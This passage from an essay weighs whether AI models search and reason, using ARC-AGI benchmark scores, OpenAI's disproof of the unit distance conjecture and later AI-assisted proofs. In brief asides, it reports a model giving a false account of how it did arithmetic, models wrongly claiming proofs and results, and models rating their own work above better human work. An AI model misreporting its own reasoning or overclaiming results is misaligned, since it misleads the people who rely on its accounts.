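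Another rule, keeping the shape with the higher digit, fits both examples. In this test grid, it would wrongly keep the 7. But if the large shape were made of 9s, both rules would give the right answer, and nobody could tell from the answer alone which one the solver had used.

Melanie Mitchell's group found that models often do something like this. *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), by Beger, Yi and colleagues, tested models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a collection of simpler grid puzzles that each involve a basic concept, such as inside and outside. The models had to give the rule in words as well as the finished grid, and people judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

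When the puzzles were presented as text, the best models produced correct grids about as often as people did, but they stated the intended rule much less often than people. Some of their rules relied on surface features, such as the digits that stood for colours. When the puzzles were presented as images, the models' accuracy fell sharply. Many of their rules still captured the intended idea, but the models failed to apply them correctly.

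One weakness of the method is that the rule a model gives may not be the one it used. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave a wrong account of how it added 36 and 59. A more direct test would change the puzzle so that the suspected shortcut and the intended rule lead to different grids, as in the puzzle above. Choosing an unintended rule that fits every example isn't a logical mistake. People see shapes in a picture, while a model that reads digits may respond to their values first. The group's results therefore show that the models tend to choose different rules from people, and that judging them by correct grids alone overstated how well they had grasped the intended ideas, but not that the models never compared possible rules.

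### Scores on versions 1 and 2

Base models did badly on the first version of ARC-AGI for years, and were still doing badly in early 2026. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did much better in December 2024. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), it scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts and 172 times as much computation. People averaged about 64% on the public evaluation puzzles in a 2024 study.

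Version 2 has the same format, but its puzzles are harder for AI. At least two people in ARC Prize's tests solved each puzzle within two attempts, though the average participant solved only about 60% of them. ARC Prize reported that the best entry in its 2025 competition, which requires programs to run offline on limited hardware, scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%. The leading commercial models score higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on version 1 and 95.8% on version 2.

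The puzzles used for scoring are not public, so memorised solutions can't explain these results. But the format has been public for years, and developers can train on thousands of similar puzzles. ARC Prize noticed in 2025 that a Gemini model used the tests' colour code in its reasoning although the code was not in the prompt. So each puzzle gives the model a new rule in a familiar format. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on version 2's public leaderboard. A specialised program can therefore solve a fair share of these puzzles without the general abilities of a large language model.

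### Games without instructions

Version 3, from March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games that have no stated rules or goal. The player must find out what each action does, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and that people can solve all of the games.

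The first results were dismal for AI. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Four months later, GPT-6 scored 99.95%. These are some of the scores that ARC Prize lists:

| Model | Date (2026) | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
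| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on version 2 but about 70 points apart on version 3, so finding a rule from a few finished examples is evidently a different skill from finding one by acting.

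Some of these differences may come from the test set-up, which strongly affects scores. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write between moves. In an alternative set-up, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and software condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level in the standard set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning.

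In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on the level of reasoning effort. With its reasoning kept, it scored at least 96.7% at every level and 99.9% at best. The best score cost about $26,000 in the standard set-up and about $19,000 with reasoning kept. Later models still show the gap. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up, where Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 81.2%.

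A search requires a record of what has already failed, and Lu and colleagues found that early reasoning models tended to lose track of this even within a single response. The standard set-up allows notes, so a low score partly reflects a poor choice of what to write down, and ARC Prize thinks a generally intelligent system should be able to manage with them. But the human players remembered their earlier thoughts, so the set-up that keeps the reasoning seems the fairer comparison. The players were also far cheaper, at about $13 per game attempted plus $5 per game completed.

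### How Astra played

A program could also win such games by trying actions blindly until something worked, but this would take many moves. When OpenAI's software carried GPT-6 Astra's reasoning from one move to the next, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. If it considered many alternatives, it must have ruled most of them out without playing them. ARC Prize can't see this reasoning, so it can't tell how Astra chose its actions.

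Astra's notes from the standard set-up are visible and show some of what it kept track of. It invented a shorthand for each game. One note lists three changes in order: extending one mechanism to length 3, retracting another to 2, and then shortening the first to 1. This is a plan several moves long, in a game whose rules Astra had to discover. Such notes contain the plan Astra chose and may not mention the ones it rejected.

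Clearer evidence of search comes from a third set-up, in which Astra could write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, model the moving patrols and compare its predictions with what happened in the game. ARC Prize found search algorithms among the tools Astra built. People had decided how the search should branch in Tree of Thoughts and AlphaProof Nexus, but here Astra itself chose to use search and wrote a program to suit the game. It may well have retrieved the basic method, since route-finding programs are common in textbooks, but it could not have retrieved the rules of the game. It checked its model of those rules against the results of its own moves.

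Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition system that works similarly and is built on an open model. Each agent tests a hypothesis about a game with a short series of actions, and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the hypotheses it has ruled out. The system scored 75.56% on version 3's public leaderboard without training on the test games. Recording rejected hypotheses and moving on to others is a form of search, but the designers built the system to work this way. Frieder attributes its score to many design and training choices combined.

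These games still have fixed rules and a definite goal, which a player can discover by experimenting. ARC Prize does not claim that a perfect score amounts to general intelligence. According to Faisal, it plans to release a fourth version in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas as well as applying known ones.

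## Has AI produced mathematical reasoning that was new?

Open problems in mathematics are a strong test of whether AI can produce something new. Nobody has published a solution to an open problem, so a model that solves one can't have memorised the whole answer. It may still have memorised the parts, because its training data includes much of the mathematical literature.

Some problems thought to be open have already been solved. In October 2025, OpenAI said that its model had solved ten of Erdős's problems. Korbonits (2026) recounts in *The Verification Problem* that Thomas Bloom, who runs the online catalogue of these problems, publicly pointed out that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Bloom was also one of nine mathematicians who examined OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and that result held up.

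### Erdős's grid

In the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, the goal is to place n points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A line of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. In a large grid with spacing 1, a typical point has 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum gives eight points. Shrinking the whole grid by a factor of √65 makes those distances 1, so n points form about 8n pairs at distance 1.

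The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both of these primes split into factors of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Choosing one factor of each prime and multiplying them gives a step in the grid:

- (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, or 4 across and 7 up
- (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, or 8 across and 1 down

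Adding a third prime of this kind, 17, doubles the number of steps to 32. But the steps also get longer, so the grid needs about 17 times as many points. The tenth such prime is 89, so the tenth doubling needs about 89 times as many points.

Since each doubling takes more points than the last, Erdős's construction gives only about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. In 1984, Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved that the exponent can't exceed 4/3. Neither this upper bound nor Erdős's lower bound changed much over the next four decades. OpenAI (2026) then announced that its model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ greater than 0, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs.

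### Letting the degree grow

The numbers in Erdős's grid belong to a number field, a collection of numbers that contains all the fractions and some others, such as i, and in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The degree of a field is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers. Numbers of the form a + bi, with a and b fractions, take two, so their field has degree 2. If the field also contains √3, its numbers have the form a + bi + c√3 + di√3, and the degree is 4.

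Erdős kept the degree at 2 and used more and more primes, whereas OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and increased the degree. In a field of degree D, a prime can split into as many as D factors, which form D/2 pairs. In Erdős's field, the prime 101 has only one pair of factors, 10 + i and 10 − i, but in a suitable field of degree 200 it has 100 pairs. Each pair doubles the number of steps, so the model could keep doubling that number without using larger primes.

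Terence Tao gives a rough calculation of the effect in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on the blog What's new. Suppose that a construction uses t primes, each about as large as T, in a field of degree D. At best there are about 2^(Dt/2) steps, and the arrangement needs about T^(Dt/2) points. The number of pairs is then

n · 2^(Dt/2) = n^(1 + log 2 / log T)

In this calculation, the exponent depends only on the size of the primes. It is 1.15 for primes near a hundred, 1.05 for primes near a million and 1.025 for primes near a trillion. The exponent stays constant if the primes are fixed, but it falls in Erdős's method because that method requires ever larger primes.

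The actual exponent is lower because the calculation leaves out problems that arise in fields of high degree. The whole numbers in these fields usually become more thinly spread, and factorisation into primes stops being unique. In 1964, Golod and Shafarevich showed how to build infinite towers of fields, each containing the one before, in which these problems stay limited as the degree rises. The model used towers of this type.

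*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a simplified proof with an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This is enough to disprove the conjecture, which allows the exponent to exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the number of points grows. Will Sawin, one of the nine co-authors, soon raised the exponent to 1.014, and by July 2026 the record was about 1.036.

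The mathematicians also explain why people had missed the idea. Sawin points out that the calculation for any single field just reproduces Erdős's result, so nothing suggests that a different field would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields and thought of raising the degree. He found the idea daunting because so many quantities change at once, and he made no progress. According to Bloom, a person would have had to spend a long time trying to disprove a conjecture that Erdős thought was true, expect other number fields to be useful, and know enough of the theory of towers to complete the disproof.

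### What the model tried on the way

OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* describes how the model got there. It's an edited summary and may be tidier than the original, but it contains many alternatives, along with calculated reasons for dropping them:

| Idea | Why the model dropped it |
|---|---|
| Start with d unit steps and mark every point that some combination of them reaches | Gives about n log n pairs, fewer than Erdős's grid |
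| Combine many separate copies of the grid | Adds points as fast as pairs |
| Use steps to evenly spaced points on a circle | Needs too many points for the number of steps it provides |
| Use powers of (3 + 4i)/5 as steps | Leads back to a weak version of Erdős's grid |
| Borrow dense patterns from finite number systems | The patterns need not exist in the ordinary plane |

The first idea in the table turns a cube's eight corners and twelve edges into eight points and twelve pairs. With ten steps it gives 1,024 points and 5,120 pairs. The model then considered combining this idea with the grid, and concluded that it needed many steps that all fit within a few dimensions. That requirement guided its next attempts.

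The model also rejected results for being too good. It estimated that a small prime that splits completely in a field of high degree might give almost n² pairs. This would break the 4/3 limit, so it looked for a loss it had overlooked. It considered a tower of fields in which the spread stays under control and one prime keeps splitting, which is close to the final construction, but it had no theorem to complete the argument. It then spent many pages trying to get its steps from units, the whole numbers of a field whose reciprocals are also whole numbers of the field, but could not show that enough units were small.

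Later the model went back to splitting primes. Korbonits quotes the start of the crucial paragraph, in which the model supposes "optimistically" that a fixed prime splits completely in a field of high degree. The model called the resulting construction "frightening" and checked it against the 4/3 limit. Arul Shankar, another of the nine mathematicians, writes that the model had been going through ideas quickly but worked quite methodically from this point on. He adds that most of its reasoning went into looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture.

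If the summary is broadly accurate, this was a search with backtracking. The model followed each idea far enough to estimate the number of pairs, compared the estimate with known limits, dropped most ideas and returned to one it had set aside. A fixed procedure explains this poorly, because the reason one idea failed often determined what the model tried next.

### Which parts were new

Alon and colleagues traced most of the proof's ingredients to earlier work:

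| Ingredient | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| A grid whose steps come from splitting primes | Erdős, 1946 |
| Infinite towers of fields with limited spread | Golod and Shafarevich, 1964 |
| Using such towers to build efficient codes | Lenstra, 1986 |
| Getting useful numbers out of split primes when factorisation isn't unique | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, 2007 |
| Making chosen primes split all the way up a tower | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, 2021 |

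They describe letting the degree grow as a novel ingredient of the argument, and they identify its key novelty as two lemmas that turn fields of growing degree into points in the plane. However, Victor Wang notes that mathematicians had already used sequences of objects of increasing degree on other problems, including some in combinatorics.

Melanie Matchett Wood objects that the model's paper did not properly cite this history. When a person leaves out such references, readers assume they didn't know the earlier work. A language model was probably trained on it, so nobody can tell which steps it worked out and which it reproduced. Wang thinks the published reasoning suggests that the model drew on the papers by Hajir and colleagues.

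However, the model doesn't seem to have copied a finished argument, because its proof was more roundabout than necessary. It balanced the use of many split primes against the drawbacks of the tower, but Sawin saw after reading the proof that one prime is enough. It also used a more awkward type of tower, for reasons that remain unclear.

Other people soon reused the method. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Bloom, Sawin and colleagues used similar techniques to settle the sum-product conjecture, which Erdős had posed in the 1970s. The original proof therefore gave mathematicians a tool they had not been using, even though most of its parts were already known.

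### The recombination argument

Some critics accept such results as impressive but say models only recombine what people have already discovered. Rafi and the security researcher Bruce Schneier make this case in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, August 2026). They sort AI's mathematical successes up to then into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. None required an extensive new theory. They regard choosing a promising direction and noticing an unexpected connection as creativity, but they think current models are weak at building deep theory. They expect this to change, probably soon.

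The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested a way to measure how far a proof is from what experts already know. In his contribution to Alon and colleagues' paper, he asks how long a list of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For the unit distance disproof, the list might begin like this:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Generalise the best construction known.
3. Try number fields of increasing degree, but keep the primes small.

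Sawin suggested the third hint and thought an expert would still have had work to do after it. Gowers guesses that the full list of hints would be fairly short, and that Guth and Katz's proof of a related result on distinct distances would need a much longer one.

The length of the list matters because a solver without hints can try every possible list. If the hints amount to k yes-or-no choices, there are 2^k possible lists. Ten choices give 1,024 lists, which a fast solver could work through, but forty give more than a trillion. A system that can make many attempts should therefore solve the problems with short lists first, including some that people had overlooked for decades.

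*What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) developed the idea in August, a few days after OpenAI announced ten more results. One was the first example of a non-sofic group, which group theorists had sought for years. Gowers noticed that the most famous AI results were mostly examples or counterexamples, but he doubts that this category explains much. Whether people call something a counterexample depends partly on what they expected, and proving a general theorem also involves finding things, such as an intermediate statement that makes the proof work.

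Gowers suggests that models benefit from knowing a great deal of mathematics and being able to make many failed attempts. This helps with some ways of finding an example, such as going through standard ones or choosing one at random. It helps less when the solver has to start with a vague description of an object and refine it step by step, because that requires judging whether an approach is getting anywhere. Gowers calls this judgement a "nose", and he had the impression that GPT-5.6 Pro didn't quite have it. The model often told him that it had reduced a problem to a narrower one, which sounded promising at first but less so after five such reductions had led to no progress.

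The recombination argument is about novelty, and it is consistent with the view that models search. Gowers describes a system that explores many branches but is worse than a good mathematician at deciding which to abandon. Such a system differs from one that can only follow a prescribed procedure.

### Proofs that came later

Both essays predate the strongest evidence against them. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one determines the other's. Roughly, it states that if P and NP differ, no efficient method can reliably distinguish puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. It follows that for many practical optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation is as hard as solving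 the problem exactly.

This was a proof of a famous conjecture rather than a counterexample. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. If she is right, it is no longer true that models only find new uses for known techniques. But this is one expert's early judgement, and mathematicians may still trace parts of the construction to older work, as they did with the unit distance proof. The result also supports Gowers's point about categories, because mathematicians usually prove that a problem is hard by constructing a way to translate other hard problems into it.

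The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to a given point can stray from a standard estimate. It's equivalent to a statement about the zeros of a particular function, which are the inputs that make the function equal zero. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had built on decades of work by mathematicians to raise the proven minimum share of the relevant zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%.

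On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

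A proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to cover infinitely many zeros, so a single lucky example could not have proved it. The result shows that AI can contribute to proofs of major theorems, which the most famous results up to August had left in doubt. It is harder to say how much of the search was Claude's, because Alpöge chose the direction.

No one can yet say whether the proof contains a new theory. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge himself called it unreadable. Gowers had said he would be convinced by a proof whose method was surprising at first but seemed natural and beautiful in hindsight. Mathematicians can't judge whether this proof meets that standard until someone works out the main ideas in its 17 million lines.

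### Would human mathematics pass?

The unit distance disproof was original work by the standards that mathematicians apply to one another. A test that ruled out known ingredients would exclude most human proofs. Erdős's grid, for example, depends on facts about sums of two squares that go back to Fermat. Daniel Litt compares the disproof with Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, both of which settled well-known problems with short, clever arguments. Gowers and Tsimerman each wrote that they would have recommended the proof to a top journal without hesitation if a person had submitted it.

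Building a new theory is a fairer standard, but very few mathematicians meet it. Gowers says that proofs with long lists of hints are very difficult for people too. A model that can't build theories could still reason through alternatives as well as most researchers do.

It's also easy to underrate an idea after seeing it. Wood thinks that if someone had gathered the right experts a month earlier and asked them for a counterexample, they would have found one, but that nobody had a particular reason to do so. Much of the difficulty was in choosing to look for a counterexample, and to look among number fields. Tsimerman, who knew the relevant mathematics and had tried, warns against calling a completed proof obvious.

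### How much comes from volume?

According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. If all of them ran the whole time, their combined running time was about 100 years. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

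People had already narrowed this search. Quanta Magazine describes computer simulations from 2013 in which Hou and Luo found a promising way for a related set of equations to break down inside a cylinder. Others had tried artificial outside forces. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the approach after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the agents didn't have to find the most important branch themselves.

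Making many attempts at a long proof helps only if each attempt is guided by good choices. Suppose a proof takes 50 decisions with ten options each. Blind guessing succeeds once in 10^50 attempts, so 10,000 agents would make no practical difference. But if a strong heuristic rules out nearly all of the wrong branches, so that each agent picks the right option five times in six, about one attempt in 9,100 succeeds. Then 10,000 independent attempts have roughly a two in three chance of finding the proof.

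Alon and colleagues say that the model produced the mathematics of the unit distance proof in one shot, before people and Codex improved the presentation. But OpenAI had given the model a collection of Erdős's problems, and did not state in its announcement how many the model failed to solve. Litt says that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from working through lists of problems and solving some, while people pick a few questions and try to understand them deeply.

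Failures often go unreported. OpenAI said each of its ten results from August had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that it didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on without solving. Wood makes the same complaint about the times a model has wrongly claimed a proof. But totals are available for two Google DeepMind systems. AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 problems, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of 67 problems.

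Unreported failures make it impossible to say how often a model succeeds, but they don't affect whether a particular proof was new. They matter more for Gowers's question about judgement. A model that solves one problem in three is probably choosing its branches well, while one that solves one in a thousand may be relying mostly on the number of attempts.

### Known techniques and first attempts

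Some AI records depend on a method that people supplied. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − x + 1. Its rank measures how many independent solutions it has in fractions, from which one can generate the rest. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) explains that the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The curves are new, and finding them took a great deal of search, but Elkies had already worked out where to look. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and settling that would probably take a new idea.

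Models also do worse when a task has no definite answer. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

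The published reasoning on unit distances shows nearly the opposite habits. The model rejected one idea after another and returned to one it had abandoned. The difference may be that mathematics provides a test for when to drop an idea. A construction gives a number that the model can compare with a known limit, and Lean rejects a faulty proof. A research report has no such check, so a model has to judge whether its first draft is good enough, and Epoch AI found that models judge their own work too favourably.
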